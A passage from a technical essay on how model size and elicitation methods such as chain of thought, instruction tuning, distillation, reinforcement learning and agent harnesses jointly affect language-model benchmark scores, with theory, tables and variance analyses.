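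Comparing the probability of the right answer with and without chain of thought would be fairer than giving credit for each correct step, because a model that answers at once writes no steps to score. With chain of thought, researchers could estimate that probability by sampling many chains for each question, as Wang and colleagues did for voting, and counting how many end in the right answer.

Existing results suggest that such a test would shrink the harm to small models more than the benefit to large ones. LaMDA 420M fell far below chance on StrategyQA's yes/no questions, probably because many of its answers were unusable. Comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would remove most of that loss. On GSM8K, the seven smallest models all lost accuracy, but by at most 2.2 points. If the models were independent, all seven would lose by chance only once in 128 times, but models from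 the same family are not independent. Unfinished chains could explain losses of this size, but not PaLM 540B's gain of 39 points.

If the small models' losses are artefacts, the gain rises from zero rather than from a negative value, which still meets the 2022 definition of an emergent technique.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, first author on both 2022 papers, draws the stronger conclusion that the change of sign is evidence of a qualitative change in the model. He suggests that small models confuse themselves when they try to reason at length. The change of sign shows that the best way to prompt a model depends on its size. But a gradual rise in the reliability of each step would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't establish that large models reason differently.

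His other arguments are harder to dismiss. One is that users often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also points to tests on which scores fall as models grow and then rise steeply, and he doubts that a different metric would make such a curve smooth.

### What written steps add in theory

The step model takes d as given, but other research attributes part of the difficulty of answering at once to the design of the transformer, the type of network used in these models. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another before the model produces a token.

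Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a size that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Their gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes over any number of inputs. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), these circuits can multiply integers or sort a list. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only a few inputs. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

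*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses earlier results to show that TC⁰ circuits can closely approximate any fixed-depth transformer. So if the usual assumptions hold, such a transformer can't reliably determine in a single pass whether a path connects two points in a large graph.

Feng and colleagues proved a similar limit for arithmetic in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). They considered expressions made of numbers and operations, calculated modulo a prime. A transformer of any fixed depth can't always give the right value directly once the expressions are long enough, even if its width grows polynomially with their length. The proof translates logical formulas into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, for example, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A transformer that could evaluate every such expression could therefore evaluate every logical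 formula, which is an NC¹ problem. That would put NC¹ inside TC⁰, contrary to the assumption.

Writing out steps lets a transformer do more serial computation than fits in one pass through the network, because each new token starts another pass that can read the results already written down. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that with about T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate. In experiments on four arithmetic problems, three of which must be solved step by step, transformers could represent the correct solution to those three only by using chain of thought.

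Prystawski and colleagues' explanation in *Why think step by step?* (2023) concerns training data instead of depth. They argue that steps help when the data link facts mainly to closely related ones. In their example, the training text may often link Paris to being the capital of France and to having an oceanic climate, but seldom link France's capital directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can use both links it has learned.

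None of this explains why small models failed to benefit. The circuit results concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, not whether training would find them, and they apply to small networks as well as large ones. If anything, they suggest that small models should benefit more, because they usually have fewer layers and so can do less in one pass. Li and colleagues did find that shallow transformers gained most, but among the language models of 2022, the larger ones gained more.

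In the step model, the theorems limit d on long problems, while the constructions that solve those problems with written steps assume that p is 1. A small language model's p can be far lower. The explanation from training data also leaves out errors on individual steps. If a model recalls each of the two links about Paris half of the time, independently, it completes the chain only a quarter of the time. The theory therefore gives a reason for a model to write out its steps, but the scale threshold depends on how reliably the model has learned to carry them out. Training can change this reliability without changing the model's size, as in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad experiment.

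## How training moves the threshold

Instruction tuning is the clearest case of the size threshold falling. In September 2021, a Google team found that instruction tuning made LaMDA models of 8B parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at 68B and above. A month later, another group reported gains at 11B and 3B.

### Instruction tuning below 68B

Wei and colleagues tuned LaMDA models of different sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on three kinds of task they had left out: inference between sentences, factual questions and commonsense reasoning. Tuning helped the large models on these tasks but hurt the small ones. They suggested, but didn't test, that learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity and make it worse at other tasks, while a large model would have room left to learn the general skill of following instructions.

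In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues used almost the same method on T5, an 11B-parameter Google model. The tuned model, T0, beat the untuned one on every dataset compared, all for kinds of task T0 had not been trained on. It also matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets. Tuning improved a 3B version too.

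The group proposed two reasons for the different result. The first is how the models learned before tuning. LaMDA learned only to predict the next token. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Its developers first trained it to restore pieces removed from a text, then, more briefly, to predict the next token. The second proposed reason is the wording of the prompts. T0's training prompts came from 36 contributors, who were free to be inventive. In one prompt, the user is an administrator of the website Quora asking whether to merge two questions.

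Sanh and colleagues' results count against the second reason. When they trained the 11B model with a single prompt per dataset, it still performed substantially better than the untuned model, and more prompts improved it further. That makes the pretraining a more likely cause, though the two groups also trained differently. T0's training batches held about a million input tokens, compared with 8,192 for the LaMDA models.

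The baselines also differed. Wei and colleagues prompted their untuned model in a style that had worked for GPT-3, because they thought the model would handle plain instructions poorly. Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same prompts as the tuned one. An untuned model probably does worse on those prompts than on GPT-3-style ones, which would make the gain from tuning look larger.

Later work on T5 also casts doubt on the idea that small models run out of capacity. Google's Flan-T5 models, which *Transformer models* (2023) lists at 80M, 250M, 780M, 3B and 11B parameters, were trained on more than 1,800 tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned all five sizes on random subsets of 8 or more of these tasks and tested them on MMLU, which was not among the tasks. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the 80M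 model peaked before the full set. If a 250M model is still improving after 1,800 tasks, it seems unlikely that 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8B model.

Capacity did affect scores on tasks that were part of the training. Those scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then fell, but larger models peaked later and lost less.

Broader tuning could make up for a large difference in size. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) reports MMLU scores of 35.9 for Flan-T5 at 223M parameters, 45.1 for Flan-T5 at 750M, and 35.6 for T0++, an 11B version of T0 trained on extra datasets. Random guessing would score 25. The smallest model therefore matched one about 49 times its size from the same T5 family. Longpre and colleagues' 3B model scored 52.4, above the 47.1 of OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175B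 parameters, although the two also differ in architecture and pretraining.

Untuned T5 models score close to 25 on MMLU at all five sizes, according to the 2022 paper by Chung and colleagues that introduced Flan-T5. That is about chance, so tuning could hardly have lowered those scores. The untuned 8B LaMDA model's scores had room to fall, so the two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest.

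### Five ways to tune the same 3B model

Longpre and colleagues also measured how tuning data changes the gain from chain of thought. They fine-tuned the 3B T5 on different collections of tasks and tested each version on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters. The table gives each version's scores for immediate answers and for answers after a chain of thought, and the gain is the difference between the two.

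| Tuning data | Zero-shot, immediate | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Gain | Few-shot, immediate | Few-shot, chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 26.2 | 33.9 | +7.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 | −4.1 |
| Flan 2022 without worked reasoning | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 12.0 | −18.0 |
| Flan 2021 | 28.1 | 26.0 | −2.1 | 28.3 | 26.9 | −1.4 |
| P3++ (the T0 prompts, extended) | 26.0 | 23.4 | −2.6 | 30.8 | 26.1 | −4.7 |
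| Super-Natural Instructions | 10.4 | 8.0 | −2.4 | 15.6 | 12.5 | −3.1 |

All five rows describe models with the same architecture, parameter count and pretraining. After training on four of the collections, asking for a chain of thought had no effect or hurt performance, as was usual for small models in 2022. After training on the full Flan 2022 mixture, which contains worked reasoning, zero-shot chain of thought improved performance. The 2022 list of emergent techniques put the threshold for zero-shot chain of thought at 175B, so training lowered it by a factor of almost 60 on this test.

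However, the effect depends on the rest of the mixture. When other versions kept the worked reasoning but dropped something else, such as the few-shot prompts, the zero-shot gain was negative again, at −1.3 to −9.0 points. The highest score in the table also came from immediate answers to few-shot prompts, so even the best of these models did better without chain of thought.

### Equal sizes, different training

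A similar comparison is possible among OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 175 billion parameters. In MultiArith tests by Kojima and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy by 15.7 points for the original model, 39.8 for the older of two instruction-trained successors and 61.0 for the newer one. The older successor's fine-tuning data ended in October 2019 and the newer one's in June 2021.

The gain almost quadrupled at a constant size, assuming researchers were right about OpenAI's undisclosed model sizes. This matters for the GPT-3 rows in the 2022 chain-of-thought tables, which mix the two generations. With worked examples in the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that the older 6.7B model scored 2.8% on MultiArith and the newer 175B model scored 91.7%. Kojima and colleagues tested the older model at 175B with the same examples and got 36.8%. On those figures, about 34 percentage points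 of the rise came with the change in size and about 55 with the change in training. Someone fitting a curve to the four published scores would attribute all 89 to size.

Codex, which was trained on code, gained about 12 points more from chain of thought on GSM8K than the newer instruction-trained model did. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company made the newer model by fine-tuning Codex. If so, instruction training lowered the gain on this test, though it made the model easier to use without examples.

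Base models differ in the same way. PaLM 62B succeeded on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA failed. In their paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from training text with more code and more languages, and from an encoding that splits numbers into digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because training that many large models would cost too much.

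Training PaLM 62B took almost as much computation as training GPT-3 (2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs compared with 3.1 × 10²³), because PaLM was trained on far more text for its size. The results on the 14 tasks therefore show that thresholds in parameters depend on training, but they are weaker evidence about thresholds in compute.

DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla both took about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, but Gopher has 280B parameters and Chinchilla 70B. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so Chinchilla was trained on roughly four times as much text. Both did well above chance on MMLU, whereas models of about 10B parameters did no better than guessing.

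A larger model sometimes succeeds without the change in training or architecture that researchers thought it would need. GPT-3 failed a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the cause might be that it processes text only from left to right, and suggested a model that processes text in both directions. PaLM, which also works from left to right, later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters.

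### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from text that a large one (the teacher) has written. To distil reasoning, developers usually start with questions whose answers they know. The teacher writes a chain of thought for each, and the developers often discard the chains that end in a wrong answer. They then fine-tune the student to reproduce the rest, token by token, by minimising

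L = −Σ log P(token | question and chain so far),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the chain and P is the student's probability. In the step model from the previous section, this can raise both the reliability of each step (p) and the share of chains that reach a usable answer (u). The student practises exactly the kinds of step that the teacher's solutions contain.

Early experiments showed that small models trained on a larger model's chains of thought can learn to use them at sizes where prompting alone had failed. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister and colleagues (2022) raised the GSM8K score of the 11B T5 from 8.1% to 22.0% by training it on chains from PaLM 540B, and to 18.4% with chains from GPT-3 175B. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) trained models as small as 0.3B parameters. These models far outperformed models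 of the same size that were only prompted, and on some tasks they beat the larger model that taught them.

Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, distilled mathematical reasoning from GPT-3.5 into T5 models of up to 11B parameters. The students improved at mathematics but got worse at other things. The capacity explanation that Wei and colleagues gave for their instruction-tuning result fits this result better.

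In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. It had fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives DeepSeek's scores for the four based on Alibaba's Qwen models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
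|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| Student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| R1 itself, 671B | 79.8 | 97.3 |

On MATH-500, size made little difference above 7B. On the harder competition problems, the 1.5B student got fewer than half as many right as the 14B student. The table has no scores for the students before distillation, so we can't tell how much distillation added. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen already specialised in mathematics, so size probably matters more for general models than these scores suggest.

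Very small student models may be unable to make full use of long chains of thought. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that students with 3B parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long chains or from larger teachers, and did better with shorter, simpler chains. Larger students did benefit from long chains, a difference the paper calls the learnability gap. For the small students, mixing long and short chains, or chains from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than using either kind alone.

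This is consistent with the 1.5B model's score of 83.9% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues compared kinds of training data, and a small student can learn a lot from long chains while learning more from short ones. They found a threshold for one ingredient of training, the long chain, at roughly the model size where researchers had hoped distillation would remove thresholds.

### Reinforcement learning on small models

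Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. It can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. If the model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 83% when p is 0.2 but only 8% when p is 0.01. A weak model trained on hard questions therefore produces almost no correct answers to reinforce. Model size matters indirectly because it affects the initial success rate, which a developer can also raise by choosing easier questions.

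*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng et al., 2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models from several developers, including Qwen2.5 models at every size from 0.5B to 32B. It matched the difficulty of the questions to each model and relaxed the answer-format rules for weaker models, which would otherwise have lost credit for correct answers in the wrong layout. Accuracy rose substantially in most settings, including at small sizes. Responses usually became longer, but longer responses didn't always contain more checking of earlier steps.

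Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen's accuracy rose to about 60%, while Llama's levelled off at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

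The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with the habits but the wrong final answer worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama seems to have lacked ways of searching for an answer rather than knowledge of the right answers. Parameter count can't explain why the models originally differed or why the difference disappeared.

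Distillation can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained a 32B Qwen base model with only reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6%. R1 is about 20 times larger, so the distilled model's result still depends on someone having trained a large model.

### Small models that use tools

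By 2026, developers were also training small models to work as agents. Ornith (2026), which develops open models, describes a training loop for its Ornith-1.5 family in which the model invents a task, writes its own scaffold (the instructions, tools and division of work it will use), and then attempts the task. Reinforcement learning rewards all three stages. The reward for a proposed task is

R = V × D × N,

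where V measures whether the task is valid and a program can check it, D whether its difficulty is right, and N how much it differs from earlier tasks. For difficulty, Ornith uses

D = exp(−(p − 0.2)² / 2σ²),

where p is the share of the model's own attempts that succeed and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from its peak. Tasks that the model solves one time in five earn the most. Because p comes from the model in training, a 9B model gets easier tasks than a 397B one, and the tasks get harder as it improves.

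The table gives the results Ornith published, with two models from other developers for comparison. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real bugs in open-source software.

| Model | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornith-1.5 | 9B | 47.0 | 70.6 |
| Ornith-1.5 | 35B, 3B active | 68.5 | 79.0 |
| Ornith-1.5 | 397B | 86.1 | – |
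| Gemma 4 (Google) | 31B | 43.4 | 52.0 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30B | 51.7 | 76.0 |

The 9B model beat a Google model more than three times its size on both tests, though by only 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench. It lost to Meta's 30B model on both. The prompted models of 2022 fell far short of this. Even at 62B, PaLM did worse with ReAct prompting than with simpler prompts.

These are a developer's own figures and need independent confirmation. Ornith's announcement doesn't include the 9B model's score before this training or without a scaffold, so nobody can calculate a gain from it. The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public, and a model may have trained on some of them. Small models' scores can also depend heavily on the harness, as Qwen3.8-27B's did in *Harness-Bench*.

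Whether the 35B model is larger than the 9B model depends on whether size means the parameters a model stores or those it uses for each token. The 35B model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 3B. It therefore does less computation per token than the 9B model, which uses all of its parameters, but it scored 21.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

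### Which thresholds are left

Instruction tuning now has almost no size threshold. The finding that it harmed 8B models came from one model family tuned on about 40 tasks. Flan-T5 follows instructions usefully at 250M parameters, and only its 80M version seemed to have too many tasks to learn.

The threshold for chain of thought on school mathematics has fallen almost as far. In 2022, chain of thought lowered GSM8K scores for models of around 8B parameters, but it has since raised scores at that size by more than 50 points. Distillation has produced useful chains of thought at 0.3B. Small models still need training that includes reasoning, as the five versions of the 3B T5 show. The gain also depends on the difficulty of the problem: the distilled 1.5B model solves most of MATH-500 but fails about 70% of AIME.

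Training has lowered the thresholds for tool use but hasn't eliminated them. Fine-tuning made simple tool calls work at about 775M parameters in Toolformer and made ReAct work at 8B, and reinforcement learning has produced a 9B model that can complete some long command-line tasks. But the largest model in the Ornith family still scores 39 points more than the smallest on Terminal-Bench. It is unclear whether training has lowered the threshold for unaided self-critique. Reinforcement learning made the gain from self-critique positive for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Google hasn't published that model's size, and the study didn't repeat the training on a series of smaller models.

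Factual knowledge is especially hard to train into a small model. In their paper on emergence, Wei and colleagues point out that a model answering questions from memory may need enough parameters to store the facts, and better reasoning can't supply a fact it hasn't stored. After training on broadly the same tasks, the 3B-parameter Flan-T5 scored more than 16 points higher than the 223M version on MMLU, which depends partly on recall. A search tool can supply missing facts if the model can choose suitable searches and use the results.

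## Whether the effects of scale and elicitation can be separated

People who say that the effects of scale and elicitation can't be separated may mean that nobody can measure how well each model does with each technique, tell how much of an improvement came from the larger model rather than the technique, or predict how a technique will work on a model it hasn't been tried on.

The claim about measurement is wrong for any model that researchers can still run, because they can test it with and without the technique. The claims about credit and prediction are harder to settle.

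### Dividing the credit for one improvement

The GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues published for the smallest and largest PaLM models show the difficulty with credit.

| PaLM model | Without chain of thought (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Gain from size | +13.0 | +52.8 | |

The score rises by 52.0 points from the 8B model without chain of thought to the 540B model with it. If we add scale first, scale accounts for 13.0 points and chain of thought for 39.0. If we add chain of thought first, it accounts for −0.8 points and scale for 52.8. Both splits add up to 52.0 and use the same four measurements, so further testing of these two models could not show that either split is right.

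A common compromise is to average the two orders, which attributes 32.9 points to scale and 19.1 to chain of thought. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide joint earnings among partners. It treats the two causes alike, but it is still a convention, and chain of thought didn't raise either model's score by 19.1 points.

The interaction doesn't depend on which of scale and elicitation we consider first. It is 39.8 points whether we take the difference between the two gains from chain of thought (39.0 and −0.8) or between the two gains from size (52.8 and 13.0). It does depend on the unit of measurement, since a technique can add more points to a large model's score while multiplying it by less. Once researchers have fixed the test and the scoring, they can measure the interaction like any other quantity.

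Most practical decisions don't require dividing credit between scale and elicitation. Someone who already has the 540B model and is deciding whether to use chain of thought needs to know the 39.0-point gain from using it. Someone who has already decided to use chain of thought and is choosing a model needs to know the 52.8-point gain from scale.

### The two-factor formula

With more than two models or techniques, researchers usually write each score as a sum. For a model m running in a harness h,

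score = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε.

Here μ is the average score over all model-harness pairs, α_m is the model's average minus μ, and β_h is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is the pair's average score minus μ, α_m and β_h, and ε is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

The formula also works with chain of thought in place of the harness. For the four PaLM scores, μ is 20.95, the size effects are ±16.45, the technique effects are ±9.55, and the interaction is ±9.95. The 540B model with chain of thought scores 20.95 + 16.45 + 9.55 + 9.95 = 56.9. The two size effects differ by 32.9 and the two technique effects by 19.1. These differences equal the credit that size and technique get from averaging the two orders, so the formula assumes that convention.

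Estimating the terms cleanly requires a balanced design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks the same number of times. If the strong models ran only in the good harnesses, we could not separate α from β. Each pair also needs repeated runs, because with only one we could not distinguish an interaction from chance.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) used such a design in *MedicalHarness*. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and operating hospital websites. They kept the tasks, the software serving the models, each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the one-hour time limit the same. They let the prompts, tool formats and stopping rules vary by harness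 because they wanted to compare those.

Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. Wang and colleagues group the interaction with the harness and report that together they account for about a quarter. They could equally have added it to the model's share, making that 70%, so the division of credit between model and harness depends on where the interaction is counted.

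The shares varied widely by type of task. On long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25% and the interaction for about 15%. Replacing the ZeroClaw harness with Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on these tasks from 0.36 to 0.80, but Qwen3.6-35B's only from 0.67 to 0.86. On clinical data processing, where success was rare, repeated runs differed from one another about as much as the models did.

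On the two kinds of task that require an answer, calculations and patient histories, harnesses differed mainly in how often a run produced one. The share of runs with an answer varied by up to 0.54 between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually varied by only 0.02 to 0.06. Much of the harness effect on these tasks therefore comes from whether a run produces an answer, rather than how good the answer is.

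The researchers also built a simple harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Switching off the mechanism that summarises old history lowered Qwen's score on patient histories by 0.12 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.06. Removing a tool for writing and updating a plan made no difference to Qwen's score on the hospital websites but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 0.18. The effect of each technique therefore depended on the model, and a comparison of whole harnesses can't isolate such interactions. GPT-OSS-120B stores over three times as many parameters as Qwen, but the models come from different developers, so these differences aren't evidence about the effect of size.

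### Why studies disagree about models and harnesses

Other measurements from 2026 appear to contradict one another. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

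The design wasn't balanced. Each model ran in a generic harness, Terminus-2, and in its own developer's harness, so no Claude model ran in OpenAI's Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. The results therefore can't show how well a developer's harness would suit another developer's model, where a large interaction between model and harness might appear.

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reaches the opposite conclusion for long tasks and frontier models of similar ability. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per combination. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

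| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

On average, the variance of a model's scores across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance of a harness's scores across models. Applying the two-factor formula to the paper's table attributes about 88% of the variation to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model. All three shares include run-to-run noise, because the table averages the two runs.

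The ratio of 7.8 also understates how much larger the harness effect is than the model effect in this grid. Wang and colleagues prove that in balanced designs the interaction adds equally to both variances, and here it makes up about three quarters of the model variance. Without the interaction, the harness variance would be about 30 times the model variance.

The choice of models and harnesses explains most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and the models' averages differ by less than two points. They made their harnesses very different by design. The minimal one doesn't retry failed actions, check the model's work or shorten long histories, while the full one does all three. Shi and colleagues did the reverse, comparing models of very different strength in harnesses that are all in regular use and mostly come from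 large AI companies.

The PaLM scores show how much this choice matters, even with the same technique, test and model family. The table gives the share of variation that the two-factor formula attributes to each cause, for two pairs of models.

| Models compared | Size | Chain of thought | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B and 540B | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| 62B and 540B | 24% | 69% | 7% |

The shares of variation attributed to size and chain of thought depend on which models are compared, so they can't be carried over to another set of models. Size looks three times as important as chain of thought when the comparison includes the 8B model, but chain of thought looks almost three times as important as size when the 62B model replaces it. Both table rows are correct for the models they compare.

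Other studies show the same effect. In *Harness-Bench*, the average scores of the eight stronger models differ by at most 4.9 points, less than the gap between the best and worst harness for each of those models. In *MedicalHarness*, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness on all four kinds of task when all five models were included. With only the three main models, changing the harness had the larger effect on long patient histories, where the harness variance was 1.45 times the model variance.

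Zhang and colleagues claim the figure of 7.8 only for comparable frontier models. They point out that leaderboards, the usual evidence that two models are comparable, already depend on the harness. Their finding that the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons calls for some caution, because each score comes from 200 attempts. Chance alone could move a score by up to about 3.5 points, which is more than most of the gaps between models.

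Comparisons between models of very different sizes, such as 8B and 540B parameters, are more relevant to the question of scale. But in all of these studies, the models differ in much more than size.

### Interactions and rankings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, measured interactions pair by pair. They combined four harnesses with four main models, using six benchmarks in total, though not every model ran on all six. Besides task scores, they measured how often a run ended normally with a result that could be scored, right or wrong. For each pair, they then calculated the residual

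Δ = pair's rate − model's average − harness's average + overall average,

which is γ_mh applied to completion rates. A residual of +5 means that the pair finished properly 5 percentage points more often than the separate averages of its model and harness would suggest.

The residuals changed sign between benchmarks, so a harness that suited a model on one kind of task could suit it badly on another. The harness in which a model got its best task scores also wasn't always the one in which it most often finished properly. OpenCode ranked first when results were averaged over models, but the order of the other harnesses depended on which models and benchmarks were included.

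Interactions also limit what a leaderboard can show about models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 benchmarks to find out whether a ranking would stay the same with new tasks and new harnesses. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For one benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a harnesses, they use

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_IM/n_i + V_MA/n_a + V_e/(n_i·n_a)).

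V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, V_IM is the variance from the interaction between models and tasks, V_MA is the variance from the interaction between models and harnesses, and V_e is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n_i, the number of tasks, but doesn't change V_MA/n_a, where n_a is the number of harnesses. If V_MA were as large as V_M and a benchmark used two harnesses, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, even with unlimited tasks.

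Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness) had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097.

The data are also very incomplete. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the leaderboard they studied had 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. Statistical methods can still estimate the interaction from such data, but the estimate will depend heavily on assumptions. An interaction that is easy to measure in principle may remain unmeasured because nobody has paid for the runs.

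### Expressing a technique as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare techniques that improve different tests. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They calculate it in four steps:

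1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ at which a model without the technique would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures a technique's benefit by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much. The paper uses published results, usually to find a lower bound on the CEG. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG was more than 20 on those tests. Most of the techniques studied had a CEG above 5 and some above 20, which is presumably where the AI Security Institute gets its figure of "five to twenty times". Fine-tuning for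 a technique typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. Generating 100 solutions and keeping the best-rated one had a CEG above 26 but used about 200 times as much compute per question.

A CEG is always measured on a particular test. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues say that gains from techniques and from scale may interact, but they don't try to quantify this. They calculate each CEG at the model size used in the paper that introduced the technique.

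The PaLM scores on GSM8K show what that leaves out. Google trained the three PaLM models on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter counts.

| PaLM model | Score without chain of thought (%) | Score with chain of thought (%) | CEG from the measured scores | CEG from a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | below 1 | about 0.6 |
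| 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | above 8.7 | about 66 |
| 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | unknown | about 225 |

Chain of thought made PaLM 8B worse, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was below 1. PaLM 62B with chain of thought easily beat PaLM 540B without it, so at 62B the technique was equivalent to more than 8.7 times the compute. This is close to the published figure for chain of thought, a CEG above 9. The CEG at 540B can't be measured this way because there was no larger PaLM to compare with.

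The last column comes from extending an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the scores without chain of thought to the model sizes where it would reach the scores with chain of thought. These estimates are rough. A straight line through the 62B and 540B scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would give the largest model a CEG of about 26,000 instead of 225.

A technique could have the same compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at every model size if using it always had the same effect as multiplying training compute by a fixed factor. Its gain in points could still vary with size, because scores rise faster at some sizes than at others. But if larger models always score higher without the technique, it couldn't help some models while hurting or not affecting others. A technique that only helps models above a certain size therefore can't have a single CEG.

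### Predicting untested combinations

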